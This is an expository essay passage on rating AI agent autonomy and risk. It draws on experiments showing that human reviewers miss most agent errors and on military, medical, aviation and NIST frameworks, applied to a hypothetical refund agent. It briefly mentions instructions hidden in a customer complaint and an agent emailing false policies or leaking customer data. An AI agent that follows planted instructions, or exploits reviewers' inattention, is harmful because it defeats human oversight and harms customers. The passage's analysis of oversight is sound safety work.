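Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. Suppose the refund agent starts a second agent to check for fraud, and the second agent asks the first for approval at every step. The second agent has low autonomy by their definition, even though no person is involved. This definition is useful to an engineer who wants to know which agents will work well together, but it could mislead someone choosing safeguards because it doesn't distinguish an AI's approval from an employee's. The shop would do better to treat the two agents as one system and ask where a person is involved.

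Hsu and colleagues deal with this outside the autonomy tier, in their profile's list of twelve kinds of action an agent may take. The last is creating or delegating to other agents, which they label "amplifying". They also point out that several agents can do together what none could do alone. One might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. So they would test the whole group and record who may delegate what to whom.

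### Whether autonomy is one quantity

If each stage of a decision can have its own degree of automation, a single level can't describe them all. For example, an agent that gathers evidence on its own but never acts ranks low on any scale that measures action. Yet if it fails to retrieve a crucial record, an employee who carefully reads everything on the screen can still approve the wrong refund.

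Trumpler and colleagues object that a handful of levels is too coarse, that assigning them takes subjective judgement, and that a level assigned once can't reflect later changes in how an agent is used. They propose scoring autonomy from a record of each task instead. The record shows whether a person delegated the task to the agent outright, whether the agent consulted anyone along the way, and whether the person and the agent worked on it together. The organisation can then add up the results for an agent or a whole system and watch for changes.

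Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The link between autonomy and cost was weak. With more autonomous agents, companies further from the customer did better and those closer to the customer did worse. They take this as a sign that autonomy and capability are separate dimensions. A continuous score also shares a weakness with levels, because an approval that someone gives without reading the request is presumably still recorded as a consultation.

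A single rating for a product could miss much of the variation in how much autonomy developers give it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave coding agents in each of 11 activities. For testing, 53% gave high autonomy, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Most of the rest was explained by neither, and included measurement error. Someone who knew which product a company uses, or even what for, would therefore know little about how closely any one developer supervises it.

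Defenders of a single scale can reply in a few ways. Feng and colleagues exclude capability and authority from the concept of autonomy, which leaves something narrower to rate. Hsu and colleagues keep one tier and use modifiers to record the complications. Perhaps the best defence, suggested by the driving standard, is that a scale can be useful without capturing everything about autonomy if it answers one practical question, such as who takes over.

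That defence works when the answer is the same for everything important the system does, but for the refund agent the answer varies. Nobody approves a $150 refund, an employee may approve a $500 one, and nobody watches the agent read customer records. The shop could rate each kind of action separately, or rate the whole agent by its least supervised consequential action. The second option is simpler and more cautious, but the rating doesn't reflect the approvals the shop does require.

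### How often people catch the errors

Every middle level assigns a person part of the work of keeping the system safe. Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that the person does that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. People affected by this bias overlook problems that the system fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

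The design of a review step can make the bias worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers varied three things: whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

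A shop could easily create the same problem by accident if it lets employees approve a refund with one click but makes them write an explanation to reject one. Rejecting then takes more work than approving, even though the review exists to catch refunds that should be rejected.

Reviewers may not realize when they miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8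 minutes on tasks where they did not.

A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they aren't reading the requests, because most are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 testers to work with the agent and changing the text of one request in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more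 requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify replacing most permission requests, by default, with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them. If an employee caught wrong refunds at that rate, the shop's four mistakes a day would fall to about three and a half.

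Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem almost as likely as developers overall to approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions this way, and those working on safety-critical systems did so more than others for six of the seven types of action. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. But they suggest a problem for any scheme that responds to a high impact level by adding an approval step, because developers on safety-critical systems reported reviewing less closely.

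### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving individual actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

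Anthropic plausibly interprets this as active monitoring, but the figures count interruptions, not the errors that users missed. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many interruptions therefore had more to do with getting the work done than with preventing harm.

The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so supervision may decrease on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. An Anthropic model classified the actions without access to any reviews elsewhere in a customer's system.

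### Oversight that works, and how to test it

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argued that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV depends on the kind of oversight he criticises. He proposed that an agency show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could adopt the system.

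Green wrote before the current generation of agents, and some studies of agents are more encouraging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often avoided them by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, and they paid less attention to the rest of the page. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better with a person in the loop than alone.

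These results are consistent with the low catch rates, because people can supervise an agent in other ways besides answering permission requests. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers doing at least four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the results. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan gives users something to disagree with before the work starts. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without reading them.

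For the refund agent, this suggests that an employee's time is better spent on the rules for refunds and a few unusual claims than on 400 routine payments. If the shop keeps an approval step, it can test whether the step works. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. With ten a week, the shop would have about 40 results after a month, enough to tell a reviewer who catches most errors from one who catches almost none.

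## Safety standards that already combine severity with autonomy

Engineers who certify weapons, medical software and aircraft systems have long had to decide how closely to examine software that can hurt people. In all three fields, they consider how bad a failure would be and, in some form, how far the software acts without a person. Their standards rate this autonomy on a separate scale.

### The argument for two ratings

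The case for using both ratings goes like this:

- The harm from an error depends on what the system can affect.
- People stop fewer errors when nobody stands between the system's output and its effect.
- Controls cost money and time, so an organisation cannot apply all of them to every system.
- The controls it requires should therefore increase with both severity and autonomy.

Few people would dispute that consequences matter. Cost also matters, because if controls were free, an organisation could give every system the strictest ones. The claim that people stop errors needs more scrutiny. A reviewer who catches one error in seven is better than no reviewer, but if an organisation relaxes other controls because it has a reviewer, the reviewer has to make up for the lost protection.

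expected loss = number of errors × share that nobody catches × average harm per error

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors cuts the expected loss by 90%, while one who does no better than Anthropic's testers cuts it by only 14%.

The US military standard relies on all three premises, including the one about cost. The international framework for medical software relies on the premises about consequences and people's ability to notice errors, but not the one about cost, because it requires no controls. The European aviation regulator scales its requirements to both ratings, and it would have no reason to do so if meeting them cost nothing.

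Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the military standard sets lighter requirements when a person has to complete each command. Either approach can work, but an organisation counts the same approval step twice if it uses that step both to lower a system's tier and to satisfy a control in that tier.

### The US military's table

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how engineers should find and reduce hazards in defence equipment. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, they replace probability with autonomy, meaning the degree of control the software has over the hardware. The Department explains that the probability of one software function failing is very hard to determine and cannot be estimated from past data.

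Severity has four categories, and meeting any one criterion is enough. The Department also has criteria for environmental damage, which this table omits:

| Severity | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
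| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

The degree of control has five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and nothing can reliably detect a problem and step in first.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers software that displays a warning to which an operator must respond immediately.
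3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each defined hazard. Software that supplies critical information can also qualify if it has the same safeguards.
4. Influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact: the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

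Engineers look up the two categories in a table to find the software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

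The index then determines the minimum work, which the Department calls "level of rigor" tasks:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
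| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not applicable |

The last column is relevant to cost. A programme manager who doesn't want to pay for the index 1 tasks can skip them only if the responsible authority, a senior official, formally accepts a high risk in their own name.

Autonomy affects the index less than the five categories might suggest. Going from semi-autonomous to autonomous changes the index only when severity is critical. When severity is negligible, the first four categories all give index 4. Even software that only informs an operator needs in-depth testing and two kinds of analysis if an accident could kill someone.

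### How good the human check would have to be

The money thresholds, each ten times the one below, provide a rough test of how much credit the table gives to a human check. For semi-autonomous software, reducing severity from critical to marginal relaxes the index from 2 to 3, and so does moving the software to the redundant category while severity stays critical. These two changes reduce expected loss equally only if the added person and safeguards stop about nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise get through.

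Safety engineers sometimes assume that people are this reliable. In a supplement for one of its test centres, the Department of the Air Force (2026) puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at between 0.001 and 0.1, or at worst one failure in ten. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied missed 61% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. The tasks are different, since pressing a button when a light comes on, as an operator has trained to do, is easier than finding a mistake in plausible work. Reviewing an AI agent's output is mostly the second kind of task.

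The Air Force also limits how much human checks can lower an accident's rated likelihood. If engineers rely on a person as a main safeguard against a hazard, they may not rate the accident as less likely than level C ("occasional" in the parent standard). In that standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic accident at level C is still a high risk.

### What the index leaves open

The criticality index tells engineers how hard to examine the software, and leaves the choice of safeguards to another part of the standard. There the Department lists types of safeguard from most to least effective:

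1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered safety features.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on the last type alone. An instruction for employees to check an agent's work would be of that type. The $200 limit on the refund agent's payments is closer to an engineered feature, if software enforces it.

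The list is general and does not match particular safeguards to each index. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for doing little to define mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and describes how engineers could apply a car safety standard in a military setting. An organisation that used the index as its tier would know how much analysis and testing to do, but would still have to write its own control baseline.

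The Department has amended the 2012 edition once. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, dates the amendment to September 27, 2023 and lists it as current. In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a presentation to a defence engineering conference, DeLuca and Vega said that Change 1 dealt with reducing harm to civilians. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would go ahead, they said, only if a joint working group recommended it and a standards council approved it. The Air Force supplement, dated May 1, 2026, still cites 882E with Change 1.

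### One valve at two settings

Suppose software controls the cooling valve in a generator hall where nobody works. A wrong command could destroy $3 million of equipment without injuring anyone, so the severity is critical.

In the first setting, which is category 1 with an index of 1, the software opens and closes the valve by itself, and the equipment would overheat before anyone or anything could intervene. In the second setting, which is category 3 with an index of 3, the software issues a command but an operator has to turn a key to complete it. Independent temperature sensors and a mechanical relief valve also protect against each hazard the engineers have identified.

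| Required task | Software acts alone | Operator completes each command, with independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the design | Yes | No |
| Analyse the code | Yes | No |
| In-depth safety testing | Yes | Yes |

The operator's key alone would not move the software to category 3, because the definition also calls for redundant, independent safeguards. Similarly, an organisation may add only an "approve" button to an AI agent. If the approver stops reading what they approve, no other safeguard remains, so adding the button arguably shouldn't change the agent's control category.

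The refund agent controls no hardware, so the standard wouldn't apply to it, but the shop could borrow the money thresholds to see what index the table would give. The most the agent could wrongly pay in a day is $80,000, which counts as negligible under the standard. The index would be 4 whether the agent paid refunds alone or an employee completed each one. If a fault went unnoticed for two days, the loss could reach $160,000, which is marginal. An autonomous agent would then have an index of 3, while one with an employee and independent safeguards would stay at 4. The autonomous agent would need an analysis of its requirements and architecture, and more thorough testing.

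An $80,000 loss might bankrupt the shop, so a business borrowing the table would need to set thresholds that fit its own size. The Department allows programmes to use different severity definitions with formal approval.

### Medical software: what the output is for

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device, such as a program that analyses scans on an ordinary computer. It combines the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output for the healthcare decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces the resulting table on its website:

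| Patient's situation | Output informs management | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category IV has the greatest potential effect on patients or public health, so the numbers run in the opposite direction from the military index. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. Output used to "treat or diagnose" leads to immediate or near-term action. Output used to "drive" management guides what happens next by helping with a diagnosis or treatment, or by identifying early signs of disease. Output used to "inform" management doesn't trigger any immediate or near-term action.

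For example, software that diagnoses strokes from brain scans so that doctors can treat patients at once would be in category IV. Software that gathers background information on treatment options for the same patients would be in category II.

The columns rate how close the output is to an action, which is related to autonomy but not the same. A program that sends treatment instructions directly to another device and one that gives a doctor a diagnosis are both in the "treat or diagnose" column, although only with the second does a doctor have a chance to disagree.

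The rows, which rate the patient's situation, already include some of what an autonomy rating would measure, because they depend partly on whether people can notice errors. IMDRF describes a serious situation as one where treatment can normally wait long enough for the user to have a chance to spot a wrong recommendation. It treats a serious situation as critical if patients or other lay users rely on the software without professional support.

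IMDRF did not intend the categories as a regulatory classification. Each country's law still determines what a manufacturer must do, so two products in category III could face different requirements in different countries.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 framework without replacing it. It adds autonomy to the features a manufacturer should consider describing, with four degrees:

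- Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervention.
- Conditionally autonomous: this happens only for certain results or circumstances.
- Supervised: nobody has to approve the output, but a user watches and can intervene or stop the device.
- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making a decision.

IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The main danger is that the software will classify an abnormal scan as normal, because the clinician will then never see it. The refund agent has a similar weakness if it decides which claims are unusual enough to pass to an employee.

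The four degrees help a manufacturer identify hazards and can inform a classification under another scheme, but IMDRF does not use them to change a product's category. In a September 2025 update, IMDRF (2025) still listed the 2014 framework among its publications.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs is a closer match to the two-axis idea. It rates "model influence", the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence, and "decision consequence", the seriousness of the outcome if the decision is wrong. Together these determine the model's risk, and a riskier model needs stronger evidence that its results are credible. If a drug company used a model's prediction alone to decide which trial participants could go home without monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, both ratings would be high. If every participant also had a reliable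 blood test, the model's influence would fall, but the consequence of a wrong decision would stay the same.

Influence is closer to the "principal basis" test for US agencies than to autonomy, because a model can have great influence even if a committee of doctors discusses its output for a week.

### Aviation: levels from 1A to 3B

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its AI levels on the relationship between the system and the person who uses it. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office has used the same six sublevels, which Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, lists by name:

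| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Gathers or processes information for a person |
| 1B | Human cognitive assistance | Helps a person choose what to do |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Carries out tasks that a person has assigned to it |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and the two can reassign tasks as they go |
| 3A | Overridable decisions and actions | Decides and acts, but a person can override it |
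| 3B | Non-overridable decisions and actions | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

EASA also has a Level 0 for systems that provide information without supporting decisions. Mutuel expected the Army to receive requests to field systems from Level 1 to Level 3A, which excludes systems that nobody can override.

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives that an applicant has to meet, such as analysing how the AI could fail or showing that its training data is suitable. The AI level determines which objectives apply. The system's criticality, meaning how badly a failure could affect safety, mainly determines how strictly the applicant must meet them, for instance whether someone independent has to check the work. In slides about its 2025 proposal, EASA marked some objectives as applying from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2.

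Under EASA's approach, a system that suggests an airport for an emergency landing and one that suggests how much coffee to load would both be at Level 1B. They would have the same objectives for that level, but the landing system would have to meet them more strictly. If the landing system also began to fly the diversion, it would move to a higher level and gain new objectives. EASA keeps the ratings for autonomy and severity separate, whereas the military table combines them into a single index. An applicant to EASA has more to look up, but can see which requirements come from autonomy and which from severity.

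EASA is still developing the rules. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal covered AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA hopes to extend the same framework to areas of aviation that the Act does not single out.

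This proposal sets out only the general framework. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

EASA's guidance is least settled for Level 3, which covers the most autonomous systems. EASA (2026) addressed this level in a draft third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comments until August 12, 2026. The draft covers operations in which the person is remote or not present at all, and adds guidance on reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and error.

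EASA has warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. This warning is consistent with the experiments on reviewers, and is a reason to check what the person at Level 1 or 2 can realistically do.

### Assumptions that general-purpose agents break

All these standards work best when someone can write down what the software does before rating it. The Department of Defense assigns a criticality index to each safety-significant software function. IMDRF bases its categories on the manufacturer's statement of intended use, and in 2025 it advised against overly general or open-ended wording. A valve controller has a short list of functions, but an agent with a web browser and a company credit card has no fixed list. Even the refund agent can send customers any email it can compose, including one that promises money the shop doesn't owe or reveals another customer's address.

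If an organisation rated such agents by the worst thing their tools allow, many general-purpose agents would get the highest severity, and the rating would no longer help anyone decide which of them needs more attention.

The military tasks also rely on engineers being able to learn how software will behave by reading its code. Index 1, the strictest, differs from index 2 only by adding code analysis. An agent built on a language model gets most of its behaviour from billions of learned numbers, and engineers can learn little from the code that runs them about which refunds the agent will approve. Index 1 would therefore add less assurance for the agent than for a valve controller. Mutuel concludes in the slides that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI, and lists other places to look for problems, including the training data, the independence of training and testing,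 and the limits on where the system operates. The Army office had started to revise its own software safety regulation accordingly.

Change control is another difficulty. The Department of Defense expects risk managers to hear about changes to a system's software, users, interfaces and missions so that they can reassess the hazards. At the Air Force test centre, engineers review high-risk hazards every year and whenever someone modifies the system. A shop that rents its AI model may not control when the model changes. If the vendor replaces the model, the shop's agent could start to interpret ambiguous complaints differently.

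Medical regulators have a partial answer in the predetermined change control plan, which gives a manufacturer advance approval for a described set of changes. IMDRF has been working on such plans and expects them to bring improved devices to patients sooner. They suit a manufacturer who can say what will change and how to test it. The shop could write a similar plan for its refund rules, but it would need the vendor's cooperation to write one for the model. IMDRF also suggests recording whether software updates itself or whether its user or manufacturer controls the updates.

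The standards also depend on knowing the hazards. Category 3 in the military table requires safeguards for "each defined hazardous condition", and engineers define those conditions partly from accidents involving similar systems. AI agents have little such history. Mutuel warns that existing methods of hazard analysis may be ill suited to the flexibility and uncertainty of some AI systems, and recommends supplementing them with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers using STPA first decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context, and ask what could cause them. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the refund agent might be:

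- Missing: it withholds a refund that the shop owes.
- Wrongly given: it pays a refund that the shop does not owe.
- Badly timed: it pays before the customer has returned the goods.
- Wrong duration: it keeps resubmitting a payment that has already gone through.

None of these requires a broken component or an intruder, so the method can find errors that don't fit well under the security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mutuel describes it as a possible approach rather than a complete solution. Engineers still have to start from a list of the actions the system can take. The shop could write that list for an agent that only reads records, sends emails and pays refunds, but an agent that can write and run its own code can take actions that nobody listed.

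## What NIST's AI framework sets and what it leaves to the user

No equivalent of an aviation authority decides how closely a shop must examine its refund agent. In the United States, the best-known general guidance the shop could use is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). This framework has no tiers and no required list of controls, though people sometimes assume it has both, like NIST's security baselines. The name adds to the confusion, because NIST also has an older Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, which is a process for managing the security and privacy risks of information systems.

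### Seventy-two outcomes and no tiers

Congress told NIST to write the AI framework in a 2020 law. NIST describes it as voluntary and intends it for any sector and any use of AI. The main part lists outcomes under four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

| Function | What it covers | Subcategories | One outcome, applied to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture | 19 | Employees know who is responsible for the agent's risks (2.1) |
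| Map | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 18 | The shop has recorded how likely and how large each harm is (5.1) |
| Measure | Testing, and tracking risks over time | 22 | The shop monitors the agent while it is in use (2.4) |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | 13 | The shop tells affected customers about errors (4.3) |

Organisations may apply all 72 subcategories or choose some of them, and NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist".

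Some of the framework's wording resembles that of a baseline. One category under Map is "Categorization of the AI system is performed", which means recording what the system does and by what method, what its limits are, and how people will use and oversee its output. Under FIPS 199, categorising a system means rating it low, moderate or high. NIST also refers to controls in several places. For example, it wants organisations to assess regularly whether their existing controls work, but it doesn't specify which controls they should have.

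The organisation also decides how much risk to accept, which NIST calls its risk tolerance. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", but a law or an industry's rules may set a limit. Where no guidelines exist, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance. One shop might accept $400 a day in wrong refunds while another might find $50 too much. Both could achieve the relevant outcome (Map 1.5) by working out their tolerance and writing it down.

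NIST comes closest to a fixed rule when it discusses unacceptable risk. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises organisations to stop developing and using the system until they can manage the risk. It also advises that risks of serious injury or death call for the most thorough process, and that systems trained on personal data may deserve attention earlier than others. None of this advice depends on how autonomously a system acts.

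### Where people appear in the framework

NIST's definition of an AI system, much like the one in the EU's AI Act, includes "varying levels of autonomy", but neither document defines the levels. Instead, NIST's framework covers the human role mainly in three subcategories and an appendix.

Under Govern 3.2, an organisation has policies to "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight". A human-AI configuration is how work is divided between people and an AI system. The shop's policy might be that the agent pays refunds of up to $200, an employee decides on larger ones, and the manager is responsible for both.

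Map 3.5 is about checking that arrangement: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". Assessing is the most demanding of these, because the shop would have to find out how many wrong refunds its employee catches. But NIST sets no pass mark, so a shop whose employee catches one in seven could document the result and decide it is good enough.

Manage 2.4 is the most concrete of the three. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to understand who is responsible for using them. NIST sets no time limit, so a mechanism that takes five minutes and one that takes a full working day could both count. The difference matters a great deal for the refund agent, which handles 400 requests over an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour, and can refund up to $10,000 an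 hour. If a manager can stop the agent within five minutes of noticing a fault, it can pay out about $800 more. If the manager has to wait a full working day for the vendor, it can pay out another $80,000.

A shop where an employee approves every refund and a shop that issues refunds without human approval could therefore both achieve all three outcomes, as long as each had written down its arrangement, assessed it and installed a switch.

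The appendix describes configurations that run "from fully autonomous to fully manual". An AI system may decide by itself, pass the decision to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST attaches no controls to these arrangements. It notes that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight.

Much of the appendix is about what researchers did not yet know in 2023. In some tasks that rely on perception, an AI system can amplify a person's biases, so the two together make more biased decisions than either would alone. In other cases they complement each other and do better. NIST called for more research on how far people have the power and incentive to challenge an AI system, and suggested collecting data on how often and why they overrule one. The experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Anthropic have since provided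 some of the missing evidence. Based on their results, a shop has little reason to trust an approval step it hasn't assessed.

### How a profile works

An organisation can adapt the framework by writing a profile, which applies the functions and subcategories to a particular setting, technology or use. It can write a Current Profile, which describes how it manages AI risks now, and a Target Profile, which describes what it wants to achieve. It then compares the two and plans how to close the gaps. Part of the shop's comparison might look like this:

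| Outcome | Current Profile | Target Profile | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Map 3.5) | An employee approves refunds above $200, and nobody knows how many errors they catch | The shop measures the catch rate every month | Put ten harmless wrong proposals a week in the queue |
| Deactivation (Manage 2.4) | Only the vendor can stop the agent | Any shift manager can stop it within five minutes | Get a switch from the vendor and train the managers |
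| Errors (Manage 4.3) | Employees correct wrong refunds without recording them | The shop records each error and tells the customer | Start an error log |

A company writes both its current and target profiles, so comparing them measures how far it is from its own goals. A company with modest goals will find few gaps. NIST doesn't prescribe a template, which makes it harder to compare one company's profile with another's.

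NIST has also written a profile that any organisation using generative AI can borrow from. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and usually cited as AI 600-1, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for managing them. The risks range from help with making weapons to environmental damage. At least five are relevant to the refund agent:

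- Confabulation, or confidently stating something false: the agent emails a customer about a 90-day returns policy that doesn't exist.
- Data privacy: it puts one customer's address in a message to another.
- Information security: someone hides instructions to the agent in a complaint.
- Value chain and component integration: the shop can't find out what the vendor used to build the model.
- Human-AI configuration: the employee who approves large refunds comes to rely on the agent and stops checking.

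The last of these covers automation bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment to an AI system. It gives the shop a name for the problem with its approval step, but no scale for rating how independently the agent acts.

The profile suggests factors for organisations to consider when they define their own risk tiers, including harm to rights or public safety and dependencies on other IT systems. It doesn't supply the tiers or specify which actions go with each.

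The profile also focuses on generative AI's output. None of the twelve risks specifically covers a system taking the wrong action with its tools, such as paying a refund to the wrong person. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it had evidence in mid-2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The public working group behind the profile focused on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents.

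People outside NIST can write profiles too. In 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published one for agents, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which organises its guidance under the same four functions. The shop could use it to fill some of the gap that AI 600-1 leaves. Like the framework, it is voluntary. The shop would still have to decide how much it is willing to lose.

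### Building a baseline for the refund agent

To turn the framework into a baseline based on impact and autonomy, an organisation has to add several things. For each of them, NIST has an outcome that shows where it would fit:

| What the baseline needs | Closest outcome in the framework | What the organisation has to add |
|---|---|---|
| An impact scale | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact (Map 5.1) | The levels and the boundaries between them |
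| An autonomy scale | Human roles and oversight (Govern 3.2, Map 3.5) | The levels |
| A combination rule | A process for deciding how much risk management is needed (Govern 1.3) | The rule |
| A control list | Planned responses to high-priority risks (Manage 1.3) | The controls for each tier |

The shop might start with these two scales:

| Rating | Impact: the most it could plausibly lose in a day | Autonomy |
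|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $5,000, with no customer records exposed | A person decides every case |
| 2 | $5,000 to $100,000, or exposure of customer records | The system acts, and a person reviews its actions the same day |
| 3 | More than $100,000 | The system acts, and nobody reviews its actions unless someone complains |

The agent could wrongly pay out $80,000 in a day, so its impact rating is 2. Suppose nobody reviews the small refunds, so its autonomy rating is 3. For its combination rule, the shop takes the higher of the two ratings:

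tier = max(impact, autonomy) = max(2, 3) = 3

It then writes a control list for each tier:

- Tier 1: a named owner, a log of every action and an off switch.
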